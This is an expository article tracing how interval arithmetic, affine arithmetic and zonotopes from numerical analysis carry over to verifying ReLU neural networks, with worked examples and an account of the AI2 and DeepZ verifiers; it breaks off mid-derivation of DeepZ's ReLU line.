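# From affine arithmetic and centered forms to zonotope and linear-bound verification of neural networks

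## Interval bounds, ReLU networks and lost dependencies

Neural network verification methods prove statements about all the outputs a trained neural network can produce on a given set of inputs. The set is usually infinite, so a verifier has to compute with the whole set at once instead of running the network on each input. The simplest tool for this is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in a calculation with a range [a, b] that must contain the true value. The resulting bounds are safe and quick to compute, but they are often much too wide, because a pair of endpoints contains no information about how one quantity depends on another.

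Numerical analysts met this defect decades before anyone verified a neural network and developed remedies such as affine arithmetic, centered forms and subdivision of the input. Since 2018, the builders of neural network verifiers have adopted most of these remedies or rediscovered them independently. The field now holds a yearly competition. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with a search that divides the problem into cases, and both parts have relatives in interval analysis. However, the older methods were developed mostly for smooth functions, and ReLU networks have many kinks.

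### What a verifier has to prove

The standard example is local robustness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, states it for a grayscale image c in class 1. The network must also assign class 1 to every image x in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of c by at most 0.1. These images form a box, with one interval per pixel. The half-width of the box, 0.1 here, is in general a threshold ε. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a condition on the inputs (such as this box), a condition on the outputs and a time limit.

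A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the network is robust over the box if the score of class 1 minus the score of class j stays positive throughout the box for every other class j. The verifier therefore needs the minimum of each difference over the box, or at least a guaranteed lower bound on it. Finding the minimum exactly is NP-hard for the networks considered here, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), which credits the hardness result to Katz and colleagues (2017), gives it as the reason verifiers typically compute a certified lower bound instead.

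A bound or a verifier is sound if it never excludes a value that the network can produce. For an interval method F and a network f, this means that f(x) lies in F(X) for every x in the box X. A sound lower bound of 0.2 on a score difference proves that class j cannot win anywhere in the box, but a bound of −0.2 is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. The competition's scoring suggests that the field considers a wrong answer much worse than an inconclusive one. Ladner and colleagues list 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer.

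### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Ramon Moore formalised interval arithmetic in the 1960s. Each operation returns the smallest and largest results its operands allow. *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) gives an example in which x lies in [2, 4] and y in [−3, 2], so x + y lies in [−1, 6] and xy in [−12, 8]. Subtraction pairs opposite ends, so [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. A computer has to round the lower end down and the upper end up, or the bounds could be unsound.

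These rules are exact when the operands vary independently. But interval arithmetic also treats repeated occurrences of the same quantity as independent, which can make the result too wide. This is called the dependency problem. For example, if x is in [2, 5], the subtraction rule gives [−3, 3] for x − x, although the result is always 0. The rule uses only the two intervals, so it gives the same answer for x − x as for the difference of two independent quantities with that range.

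A less extreme example from the same paper is x(10 − x) for x in [3, 5]. Interval arithmetic gives [5, 7] for 10 − x, and the product of [3, 5] and [5, 7] is [15, 35]. The lower end, 15, would require x = 3 in the first factor and x = 5 in the second, which is impossible. The function rises from 3 · 7 = 21 to 5 · 5 = 25, so its true range is [21, 25] and the interval result is five times as wide. The ratio is the same on the smaller input interval [3.9, 4.1], where the interval result is [23.01, 25.01], with width 2, and the true range is [23.79, 24.19], with width 0.4.

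Let f(x) = x(10 − x), with x in [4 − r, 4 + r] and r at most 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range from (4 − r)(6 − r) to (4 + r)(6 + r), which has width 20r. The true range runs from (4 − r)(6 + r) to (4 + r)(6 − r), which has width 4r. As x grows, one factor grows and the other shrinks, so their effects largely cancel, but interval arithmetic adds them. Both widths go to zero with r, but the interval width remains five times the true width.

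Rewriting the expression sometimes helps. The same function equals 25 − (x − 5)², where x occurs only once, so interval arithmetic gives exactly [21, 25] if squaring counts as one operation. Long computations can rarely be rewritten this way. Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out that the overestimation factors of successive steps tend to multiply, so one may have to cut the input into thousands of pieces to get a useful range.

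A related loss, the wrapping effect, arises in two or more dimensions because an interval box must have sides parallel to the axes. Rump and Kashiwagi note in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* that if an axis-parallel square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest interval box around it has radii √2 times as large as the original square's. This growth can accumulate exponentially in a computation that boxes its result again at every step.

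Revol (2022), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, gives a linear recurrence from signal filtering whose values settle near 14, although the computed intervals are about 10³³ wide after 100 steps. Each step multiplies disturbances by a matrix A whose spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is about 0.95, so they die out. But it multiplies the interval widths by |A|, the matrix of absolute values, whose spectral radius is about 2.2, so the widths grow. A neural network also applies one matrix after another, and each weight matrix multiplies the interval widths by its absolute values.

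### Intervals in a ReLU network

A ReLU network alternates linear layers with the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Each layer takes the previous layer's output v, computes z = Wv + b with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and applies ReLU to each entry of z. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) calls z the pre-activation values and ReLU(z) the post-activation values. The last layer usually has no ReLU. "Linear layer" is the common name, although the constant b makes the map Wv + b affine.

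Linear layers and ReLU both have simple interval rules. If the box of inputs to a linear layer has center c and a vector of radii r, the outputs have center Wc + b and radii |W|r. ReLU is nondecreasing, so it maps [l, u] exactly to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3]. Its interval is [2, 5], which ReLU leaves unchanged.

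Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each output of the first linear layer, because each input appears only once in each output. *InTAct* (2025), a work on continual learning, relies on this fact by bounding one layer at a time. The bounds can become loose in the second layer, which sums neurons that depend on the same input. *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks* (Csendes, 2024) gives a minimal example in which the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0 for x in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic yields [−1, 1]. In a fully connected network, every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, so inputs normally occur many times and rewriting the expression cannot remove the repetition.

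How much trouble a single ReLU can cause depends on its input range [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active and passes its input on unchanged. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive and outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is stable, and on this box its ReLU is just a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable: the kink at 0 lies inside the range. (*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the same names, with a slightly different convention for a lower bound of exactly zero.)

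When all neurons are stable, the network reduces to a single affine map on the box, and verification is easy. Each unstable neuron can be active or inactive, so U unstable neurons allow up to 2ᵁ combinations. From this, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) derives that the worst-case computation for exact verifiers grows at least as fast as 2ᵁ. Proving that ten more neurons are stable reduces this worst case by a factor of 1,024.

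Csendes counted how often such neurons occur as the input intervals widen, using a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons that classified the handwritten digits of MNIST. With input intervals of width 0.0001, 32 images led to at least one ReLU whose input interval contained zero. The count rose to 310 images at width 0.001, 2,389 at 0.01 and 9,178 at 0.1. The dependency problem does not affect these counts, because with only one hidden layer the intervals are exact up to rounding, and some input in the box does bring the neuron to its kink. In deeper networks, neurons can also become unstable because the dependency problem widens their input intervals, which may then contain zero even though the neuron's true range does not. A loose bound early in the network can therefore create unstable neurons in later layers, and these loosen the bounds further in any method that has to approximate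 a ReLU across its kink.

### The two-neuron example

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show most of the later differences between methods. Let the input x lie in [−1, 1], with hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). Both neurons are unstable. The network has two outputs, the sum s = h₁ + h₂ and the difference d = h₁ − h₂. At most one hidden neuron is positive for any x, so s = |x|, with true range [0, 1], and d = x, with true range [−1, 1].

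Interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 1] for both h₁ and h₂. It is also exact for d, where it gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. For s, however, it gives [0, 2], which is twice as wide as the true range, so it cannot prove that s stays below 1.5, even though this is true.

Plotting the pairs (h₁, h₂) in the plane shows why. The pairs that can occur form an L, made of the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1), but intervals replace the L with the full unit square. Over the square, the sum is largest at (1, 1), which no input reaches. The difference takes its extreme values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the inputs 1 and −1 do reach, so its bounds are exact. A further layer that uses the difference can still get loose bounds. If it computes s + d, which equals 2·ReLU(x) and has true range [0, 2], the intervals for s and d give [−1, 3].

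A different network for the same function can give tighter bounds on some boxes. If we add a layer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s), the network still computes |x| on [−1, 1], and its interval bound there is now exact, [0, 1]. But on [−1/2, 1/2] the bound is also [0, 1], while the true range is [0, 1/2]. No ReLU network computes |x| with interval bounds that are exact on all boxes, by a theorem that Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, attribute to Mirman and co-authors. The obstacle is the change from falling to rising at 0. For piecewise linear functions of one variable that only rise or only fall, Baader and colleagues construct networks whose interval bounds are exact, even when the functions have kinks.

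Intervals are also limited for classification. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, there is a valid robustness property that intervals cannot prove. They also show that intervals cannot certify any ReLU network with one hidden layer as robust within a radius α of every point when there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. For α = 1/2 that is nine points, even though some one-hidden-layer networks are robust on them.

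These theorems concern exactness and complete proofs, but there is a positive result for approximation. Baader and colleagues report that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds that are off by no more than the tolerance on any box. Such a network has to be built for the purpose, so the result doesn't help verify an ordinary trained network.

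*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) builds hard test problems from similar pairs of ReLUs, whose inputs are γ + w·(x − x₀) and γ − w·(x − x₀), with γ > 0. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ and the neurons cannot both be inactive. But on a large enough box each neuron is unstable, and interval bounds do not rule out the impossible case in which both outputs are zero. Setting γ = 0, w = 1 and x₀ = 0 turns the pair into h₁ and h₂. The following sections test each method on s and d in the same way.

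The classical remedies restore some of the lost dependence or reduce the harm from losing it. Affine arithmetic writes each quantity as a center plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns, and centered forms bound how far a function can move from its value at one point. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes symbolic methods as propagating expressions in the input variables instead of values. Subdivision cuts the input into smaller boxes. Some of these gains are large on smooth functions. For example, the error of affine arithmetic generally shrinks with the square of the input width. But ReLU has no derivative at 0, and the input range of an unstable neuron contains 0, so it is unclear how much each remedy helps on functions with kinks.

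## Shared noise symbols and exact linear layers

Affine arithmetic records dependencies between quantities that interval arithmetic discards. It stores each quantity as a short formula instead of two endpoints, and the formulas of different quantities can share unknowns. Comba and Stolfi (1993) proposed the method in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* for drawing curved surfaces, because long chains of interval operations gave ranges too wide to use. Neural network verifiers now use the same formulas, usually under the name zonotope. The formulas pass through a network's linear layers exactly, except for rounding, however many layers follow one another.

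### Affine forms and noise symbols

An affine form for a quantity x is an expression

x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ.

The number x₀ is the central value. Each noise symbol εᵢ stands for an unknown number in [−1, 1], and its coefficient xᵢ measures how strongly x depends on that unknown. The computer stores and updates only the central value and the coefficients, and never assigns values to the noise symbols.

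If we know only that a quantity lies in [a, b], its affine form has the midpoint (a + b)/2 as its central value and the half-width (b − a)/2 as the coefficient of a new noise symbol. For example, x in [3, 5] becomes 4 + ε₁. Conversely, an affine form has the range [x₀ − r, x₀ + r], where the radius r is the sum of the absolute values of the noise coefficients. The form reaches its upper end when every symbol with a positive coefficient is 1 and every symbol with a negative coefficient is −1. Converting a form to an interval and back preserves the range but replaces the form's noise symbols with a new one, so the new form no longer shows how the quantity is related to others.

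Soundness depends on a condition that Stolfi and de Figueiredo call the fundamental invariant. Between any two operations, a single assignment of numbers in [−1, 1] to the noise symbols makes every affine form equal to the true value of its quantity. For example, if x = 4 + ε₁ and the true value of x is 4.5, then ε₁ is 0.5 in every form that contains it. If each form could have its own assignment, the forms would give no more information than intervals.

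Adding, subtracting and scaling affine forms works coefficient by coefficient. Suppose x lies in [2, 5], so that its form is 3.5 + 1.5ε₁. Subtracting this form from itself cancels both the central value and the coefficient of ε₁, so x − x is exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−3, 3]. An independent quantity y with the same range gets its own symbol, so its form is 3.5 + 1.5ε₂. The difference x − y is 1.5ε₁ − 1.5ε₂, whose range [−3, 3] is correct. Identities such as (x + y) − x = y and 3x − x = 2x hold for affine forms but fail for intervals.

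### The joint range of several forms

Stolfi and de Figueiredo illustrate partial dependence with the forms

x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄ and y = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄.

The absolute values of x's coefficients sum to 9, so x lies in [11, 29]. Those of y sum to 4, so y lies in [6, 14]. These intervals alone allow every point in an 18-by-8 rectangle, but x and y share ε₁ and ε₄, which rules out many combinations. For example, x = 29 requires ε₁ = −1 and ε₃ = ε₄ = 1, so y = 11 + ε₂, which is at most 12.

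The pairs (x, y) that remain possible form an eight-sided polygon centered at (20, 10). One can build it by starting with the center point and stretching it in one direction for each symbol. The symbol ε₁ stretches the point into a segment with direction (−4, −2), ε₂ then stretches every point of that segment up and down by up to 1, and so on. Each symbol adds one pair of parallel sides. The polygon's area is 100, compared with 144 for the rectangle.

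Such a set is a zonotope, a convex polytope that is symmetric about its center. Any m affine forms in n noise symbols describe a zonotope in m dimensions, which is the image of the n-dimensional cube [−1, 1]ⁿ under an affine map. The vector of coefficients that belong to one noise symbol, such as (−4, −2) for ε₁, is that symbol's generator. A program stores the center and the generators, so it doesn't need to list the corners, which can number on the order of n² even in three dimensions. To find the maximum of a linear function on the zonotope, it takes the function's value at the center and adds the absolute value of the function's coefficient on each noise symbol.

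This is useful for checking robustness. Suppose x and y are the scores of two classes, and the verifier has to prove that x stays larger than y. Subtracting the intervals gives [11, 29] − [6, 14] = [−3, 23], which is inconclusive. Subtracting the forms gives

x − y = 10 − 2ε₁ − ε₂ + 2ε₃ + 4ε₄,

with range [1, 19], so x always wins. The order of the steps is important. A verifier that first converts each score to an interval and then subtracts gets the inconclusive result, even if it used affine forms in every layer before that.

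### Products and the errors they leave

The product of two affine forms contains products of noise symbols, so it is no longer an affine form. Affine arithmetic keeps the linear part, bounds the remainder and represents it with a new noise symbol. Take x(10 − x) for x in [3, 5], the example on which intervals gave [15, 35] and the true range is [21, 25]. The factors are 4 + ε₁ and 6 − ε₁. Multiplying them out gives

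24 + 2ε₁ − ε₁².

The standard quick rule bounds the remainder by the product of the two radii, here 1 · 1 = 1, so the result is 24 + 2ε₁ + ε₂, with range [21, 27]. Most of the gain comes from the partial cancellation of 6ε₁ and −4ε₁, which leaves 2ε₁.

The remaining error comes partly from ignoring that a square cannot be negative. *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2009) places the square of a noise symbol in [0, 1], so −ε₁² becomes −0.5 + 0.5ε₂ and the range shrinks to [21, 26].

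The advantage over intervals grows as the input range shrinks. For x in [4 − r, 4 + r], the quick rule gives 24 + 2rε₁ + r²ε₂, which has width 4r + 2r². For r up to 1, the true width is 4r, so the excess is 2r². Halving r therefore divides the affine excess by four but only halves the interval excess. At r = 0.1, the affine width is 0.42 and the true width is 0.4.

Affine arithmetic does less well where the linear terms vanish. In *Affine Arithmetic*, de Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002) evaluate (10 + x)(10 − x) for x in [−u, u]. The true range has width u², while interval arithmetic gives a width of 40u and affine arithmetic gives 2u². The affine result is therefore twice as wide as the true range, however small u is. Affine arithmetic can also give a wider range than interval arithmetic. For independent x and y in [0, 2], interval arithmetic gives the exact product range, [0, 4]. The affine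 form of the product is (1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂), which the quick rule turns into 1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃, with range [−2, 4].

Each new symbol also hides a dependence. In the first example, ε₂ is really a function of ε₁, but later steps treat the two as independent. Approximation errors can still cancel later, because they have symbols too. Comba and Stolfi describe a program that computes u = x/y, then v = √u, then u − v. The division error enters u under its own symbol, v contains a multiple of the same symbol, and the subtraction removes part of it. Interval arithmetic would add the two contributions. The errors cancel only if the program computes u once and uses it twice. In an expression like (x² + 1)/(x² − 1), a program that computes x² separately each time creates two unrelated error symbols, which cannot cancel. A neural network avoids this problem because it computes each neuron once and passes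 the value to every neuron that needs it.

Comba and Stolfi tested the method by locating a curve in a square. Their program divided the square into smaller and smaller cells and discarded a cell when the computed range of the function defining the curve excluded zero. The curve passes through 66 of the smallest cells. With interval arithmetic the program made 847 evaluations and kept 180 cells that the curve never enters, while with affine arithmetic it made 451 and kept 4. An affine evaluation takes longer than an interval evaluation, so these counts alone don't give the saving in time.

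### Linear layers without loss

A linear layer consists only of operations that affine forms carry out exactly. Let the vector c contain the central values of all neurons in one layer, and let the matrix G have one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol. The columns of G are the generators, and the whole layer has the form c + Gε, where ε is the vector of noise symbols. Applying a weight matrix W and a bias b gives

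W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

The new center is therefore Wc + b and the new generator matrix is WG. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule in this form. The rule needs no approximation and no new noise symbol. Every point of the new zonotope is the image of a point in the old one, so the layer adds no error. If the old zonotope contains points that the network cannot produce, the layer maps those points too, so existing error remains.

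Two small matrices show the difference from intervals. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], with forms ε₁ and ε₂, and let the biases be zero. The first layer has a weight matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), so it computes

2ε₁ − ε₂ and ε₁ + ε₂.

Both methods give the exact ranges [−3, 3] and [−2, 2]. The second weight matrix has rows (1, −2) and (1, 1), so the first output is (2ε₁ − ε₂) − 2(ε₁ + ε₂) = −3ε₂ and the second is 3ε₁. The affine forms give the true range of both outputs, [−3, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives radii of 3 + 2 · 2 = 7 and 3 + 2 = 5, so it returns [−7, 7] and [−5, 5].

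The gap widens if the same pair of layers repeats:

| Linear layers | Zonotope radii (exact) | Interval radii |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 and 3 | 7 and 5 |
| 4 | 9 and 9 | 43 and 31 |
| 10 | 243 and 243 | 10,063 and 7,253 |

After ten layers, the interval for the first output is about 41 times too wide. This is the wrapping effect from Revol's filter example, and here it occurs in a network without any ReLU. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, interval arithmetic multiplies the input radii by |W₂||W₁|, whereas the true radii come from |W₂W₁|. The interval radii can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. Interval arithmetic would give the exact radii if all weights were positive, but trained networks generally have weights of both signs.

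Ten linear layers in a row don't require affine forms, because one can multiply the ten matrices first and then use intervals on the product. In a real network, however, there are ReLUs between the layers, and which of them act as linear functions depends on the input box. Affine forms merge the layers automatically wherever they can. An active neuron keeps its form, an inactive neuron gets the form 0, and the next weight matrix combines them.

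The bounds are therefore exact for the whole network if all its neurons are stable on the box. The forms give the exact range of each neuron in the first layer, so the verifier can identify these neurons as stable and treat them exactly. The same then holds for each later layer. Interval arithmetic can misclassify stable neurons as unstable. In the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) that Csendes used, with x in [0, 1], both neurons are active and have the form 0.5 + 0.5ε₁. Their difference is exactly 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1]. If another neuron adds 0.5 to this difference before its own ReLU, its input is the constant 0.5 and the neuron is stable. Interval arithmetic gives an input range of [−0.5, 1.5], so the neuron is treated as unstable.

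The two-neuron example shows where the exactness ends. Its hidden neurons receive the inputs ε₁ and −ε₁. The joint range of these two forms is the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), which is correct, while intervals would allow a full square. But both neurons are unstable. Suppose the verifier uses the crudest rule for an unstable ReLU, which is to give its output interval a new noise symbol. Then

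h₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂ and h₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₃,

and the forms no longer contain the link between the neurons. The sum s has the form 1 + 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₃, with range [0, 2], and the difference d has the form 0.5ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, with range [−1, 1]. These are the interval results again.

Affine arithmetic still gives a tighter bound at the next linear layer, which computes s + d. Intervals gave [−1, 3], but the affine forms add up to 1 + ε₂, which gives the exact range [0, 2]. Affine arithmetic does not recover the information that the crude rule loses at the two ReLUs, but the linear layers that follow lose no more. A better ReLU rule has to keep some of the dependence on ε₁, though no zonotope can fit the L-shaped set of true pairs (h₁, h₂) exactly, because the L is neither convex nor centrally symmetric.

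The remedy carries over well to linear layers because the rule requires only constant coefficients, and the weights of a trained network are constants. The rule does not require differentiability, although the small errors for products depend on it. Convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at many places in an image, are also linear and follow the same rule.

Tracking the shared noise symbols adds computing time, because each column of G passes through the layer like an ordinary input vector. An MNIST image with 784 pixels and one noise symbol per pixel needs 785 passes, including one for the center. Comba and Stolfi could save work by storing only the nonzero coefficients, since a quantity in a long program typically depends on few of the symbols. This saves little in a fully connected network, where nearly every neuron depends on nearly every input.

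### From computer graphics to network verifiers

Affine forms spread from graphics to the analysis of numerical programs well before they were applied to neural networks. Since 2001 the French research organisation CEA has developed Fluctuat, a tool that bounds the values and rounding errors of variables in C and Ada programs. Fluctuat uses abstract interpretation, meaning it runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of single values. An abstract domain is a family of such descriptions together with a sound rule for every operation. Intervals are the simplest numerical example.

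Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot at CEA built an abstract domain from affine forms. Goubault and Putot (2009) report that Fluctuat, which they describe as an industrial-size analyser, uses an early version of this domain with an extension for floating-point errors. *Modular Static Analysis with Zonotopes* (Goubault, Putot and Védrine, 2012) presents the domain under the heading of Stolfi's affine arithmetic, with the same two example forms for x and y as above. By 2012, Goubault and colleagues had used Fluctuat with some success, mostly on programs of up to 50,000 lines, and were aiming at control systems such as flight computers and nuclear plant protection systems.

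Analysing a program requires operations that analysing a single formula does not. After an if-statement, for instance, the analyser has to cover the results of both branches with one affine form. This operation is called a join. In an example by Ghorbal and colleagues, one branch produces 3 + ε₁ + 2ε₂, with range [0, 6], and the other produces 1 − 2ε₁ + ε₂, with range [−2, 4]. Their join is 2 + ε₂ + 3η, where η is a new symbol. It keeps the part of the dependence on ε₂ that both branches share and drops ε₁, whose coefficients have opposite signs. Its range is [−2, 6], the union of the two branches' ranges.

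Ghorbal and colleagues also released the domain as Taylor1+, part of the public library APRON, and tested it on digital filters. A second-order filter, in which each output is a linear combination of recent inputs and the last two outputs, stays within [−1.09, 2.75]. The affine bounds were very close to the exact range when they followed the filter step by step, but widened to [−5.40, 7.07] when one form had to cover every pass through the loop. Interval bounds diverged. The linear steps are exact apart from rounding, so the extra width must come from the joins and from merging symbols to make the loop analysis converge. General polyhedra were more accurate on this filter, but on an eighth-order filter they had produced no result after 24 hours, whereas Taylor1+ gave a loose bound in half a second. An ordinary feedforward network resembles the filter followed step by step, since it has a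 fixed number of layers and no loop.

An edge-detection image filter tested by Goubault and colleagues is even closer to a linear layer. Their prototype analysed a program function once, stored the result as a pair of zonotopes for inputs and outputs, and reused it for later calls with different inputs. On the filter, which is linear, reuse made the analysis 6.9 times as fast without losing accuracy. On polynomial approximations of sine and cosine, which are nonlinear, the analysis was 4.9 times as fast, but the bounds were worse by a factor of 2.23.

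Program analysis also exposed a weakness of zonotopes. A test such as x > 0, which every unstable ReLU contains, cuts off part of a zonotope, and the remaining piece is usually not a zonotope. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*, call this a known drawback and combine zonotopes with other domains to repair it.

A separate line of work came from reachability analysis of dynamical systems, which computes all the states a system can enter. For a linear system with bounded disturbances, the set of possible next states is a matrix times the current set, plus the set of possible disturbances. Zonotopes can represent both steps exactly, by multiplying the generators by the matrix and adding new generators for the disturbances. Kühn published work on zonotopes in dynamics in 1998, and Girard's *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*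 followed in 2005. Each time step adds generators, so this work needed ways to limit their number. Ghorbal and colleagues planned to use Kühn's and Girard's techniques for this.

Albarghouthi credits Gehr and co-authors with first using zonotopes to verify neural networks, in the 2018 verifier AI2. Singh and co-authors then introduced more precise rules for activation functions such as ReLU in DeepZ. Both verifiers could handle linear layers with the methods already in the 1993 paper. The new work was in handling activation functions and in scaling, because, as Müller and colleagues note, network verifiers had to adapt abstract interpretation to hundreds of thousands of variables.

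Sources differ on the origin of the zonotope domain. Albarghouthi writes that, to his knowledge, Girard introduced it in 2005 for checking systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Müller and colleagues credit it to Ghorbal and colleagues and to Singh and co-authors, citing Singh and co-authors for the exact rule for linear layers. Stolfi's bibliography of affine arithmetic lists *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), which is about verifying the type of network behind most language models, with the comment "Uses AA, that they call zonotope."

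The publication dates support crediting Stolfi with the representation and its arithmetic. Comba and Stolfi's 1993 paper contains the affine forms, the exact rules for linear operations and a description of the joint range as a projected cube. This shape is a zonotope, although they call it only a center-symmetric convex polytope. De Figueiredo and Stolfi made the connection explicit in 2002, three years before Girard's paper, when they listed Kühn's zonotope enclosures among other approaches to the dependency problem and remarked, "AA is zonotope arithmetic!" Albarghouthi's credit to Girard is more plausible if it concerns the use of zonotopes to verify systems that change over time.

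In ordinary affine arithmetic, each noise symbol varies over [−1, 1] independently of the others, which suits a box of inputs. Bonaert and colleagues extend zonotopes to inputs whose deviations are limited jointly, for example by the sum of their squares, and add rules for operations such as the softmax function and the dot product. Stolfi's comment does not cover these additions. Bonaert and colleagues report certifying robustness radii on average 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method.

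## Replacing ReLU by a line and an error term

An unstable ReLU is the first operation in a network that an affine form cannot represent exactly. Affine arithmetic's general rule for such operations is to replace the function with a straight line over the current input range and add a new noise symbol for the gap between the two. The rule does not specify which line to use. Singh and co-authors chose one for ReLU in DeepZ in 2018, and zonotope verifiers still use it. Numerical analysts call this line the Chebyshev approximation.

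### Two classical lines

Suppose x has the affine form x̂ with range [a, b], and the next operation is a function f. A line px + q represents f with error Δ if px + q differs from f(x) by at most Δ everywhere on [a, b]. The result then gets the form

px̂ + q + Δη,

where η is a new noise symbol. The term px̂ still contains all the noise symbols of x, scaled by p, so the result stays linked to x. If we plot x horizontally and f(x) vertically, the joint range of the two forms is a parallelogram with vertical sides of length 2Δ, and the line runs through its middle. The form is sound because the parallelogram contains the graph of f. Stolfi and de Figueiredo treat Δ as the measure of how much information the step loses.

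The Chebyshev approximation is the line with the smallest Δ. It is easy to find when f is convex or concave, because the graph then lies on one side of the chord joining its endpoints. A second line, parallel to the chord, touches the graph at the point farthest from the chord. The Chebyshev line runs halfway between these two lines, and Δ is half the vertical gap between them.

The min-range approximation instead makes the range of the new form equal to the range of f. For a rising function, every slope from 0 up to the smallest derivative on [a, b] achieves this, and the steepest gives the smallest error. For a falling function, the same holds with the signs reversed. Rump and Kashiwagi give formulas for both lines and illustrate them with 1/x on [1, 2], whose true range is [0.5, 1]. The Chebyshev line has slope −1/2 and an error of about 0.043, but the range of its form is [0.414, 1].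 The min-range line has slope −1/4 and a larger error of 0.125, but its form has the exact range.

Which line is better depends on how the result is used. If later steps combine it with other quantities that depend on x, a small error usually matters more, because the part that is linear in x can cancel and the error cannot. If the result goes straight into a comparison, the exact range matters more. *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package*, from Rump's MATLAB interval toolbox INTLAB, notes that Chebyshev is often preferable over several operations but includes a counterexample. For sin(x − x²) with x in [0.5, 0.6], min-range gives [0.2377, 0.2475] and Chebyshev gives the wider [0.2377, 0.2499].

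### How AI2 cut the zonotope at zero

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018), the first zonotope verifier for neural networks, treated each ReLU as an if-statement instead of replacing it with a line. If the neuron's input is at least 0, the vector of neuron values stays the same. Otherwise, the neuron's entry becomes 0. For every unstable neuron, AI2 split the zonotope into one part for each case, applied the matching operation to each part and joined the two results into one zonotope.

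Gehr and colleagues follow the procedure on a small example. A linear layer has produced the forms

x₁ = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ and x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

The first neuron has range [−2, 2] and the second has range [1, 3], so only the first is unstable. For the case x₁ ≥ 0, AI2 restricts ε₂ to [0, 1]. The restricted zonotope covers every point of the old one with x₁ ≥ 0, but it also contains points where x₁ is as low as −1, because the exact cut is not a zonotope. For the case x₁ < 0, AI2 restricts ε₂ to [−1, 0] and sets x₁ to 0, which leaves a vertical segment. This segment lies inside the zonotope from the first case, so the join returns that zonotope unchanged. The final range for ReLU(x₁) is [−1, 2], so AI2 cannot prove that the first output is nonnegative, although ReLU never returns a negative number. It can still prove that the second output is at least as large as the first, which was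 the aim in this example.

The method loses precision because the cut adds points, as in the example, and the join may add more when neither part contains the other. It is also slow, because AI2 handles the neurons of a layer one after another and needs two cuts and a join for each unstable one. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018), which introduced DeepZ, singles out the join as the slow operation.

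AI2 could reduce the loss by postponing joins. It then kept up to N zonotopes, with N between 2 and 128 in the tests, and when there were too many it joined pairs whose bounding boxes had nearby centers. This let it prove stronger robustness properties than it could with a single zonotope. Even with one zonotope, and before anyone had a good ReLU rule for zonotopes, AI2 proved substantially more than with boxes and handled convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons.

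### DeepZ's line for ReLU

DeepZ treats stable neurons exactly and replaces ReLU at each unstable neuron with one line and one error term. Let an unstable neuron's input x have the form x̂ with range [l, u], where l < 0 < u. The graph of ReLU on this range runs along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u).

Consider a parallelogram with vertical sides at l and u and two parallel edges of slope λ. For any λ between 0 and 1, the line λx stays on or below the graph and touches it at the origin, so it can serve as the lower edge. The upper edge has to pass on or above both endpoints of the graph. To clear (l, 0) it has to lie at least −λl above the lower edge, and to clear (u, u) it has to lie at least (1 − λ)u above it. The required height is the larger of these two numbers. The first grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the height is smallest when they are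 equal, which happens at

λ = u / (u − l).

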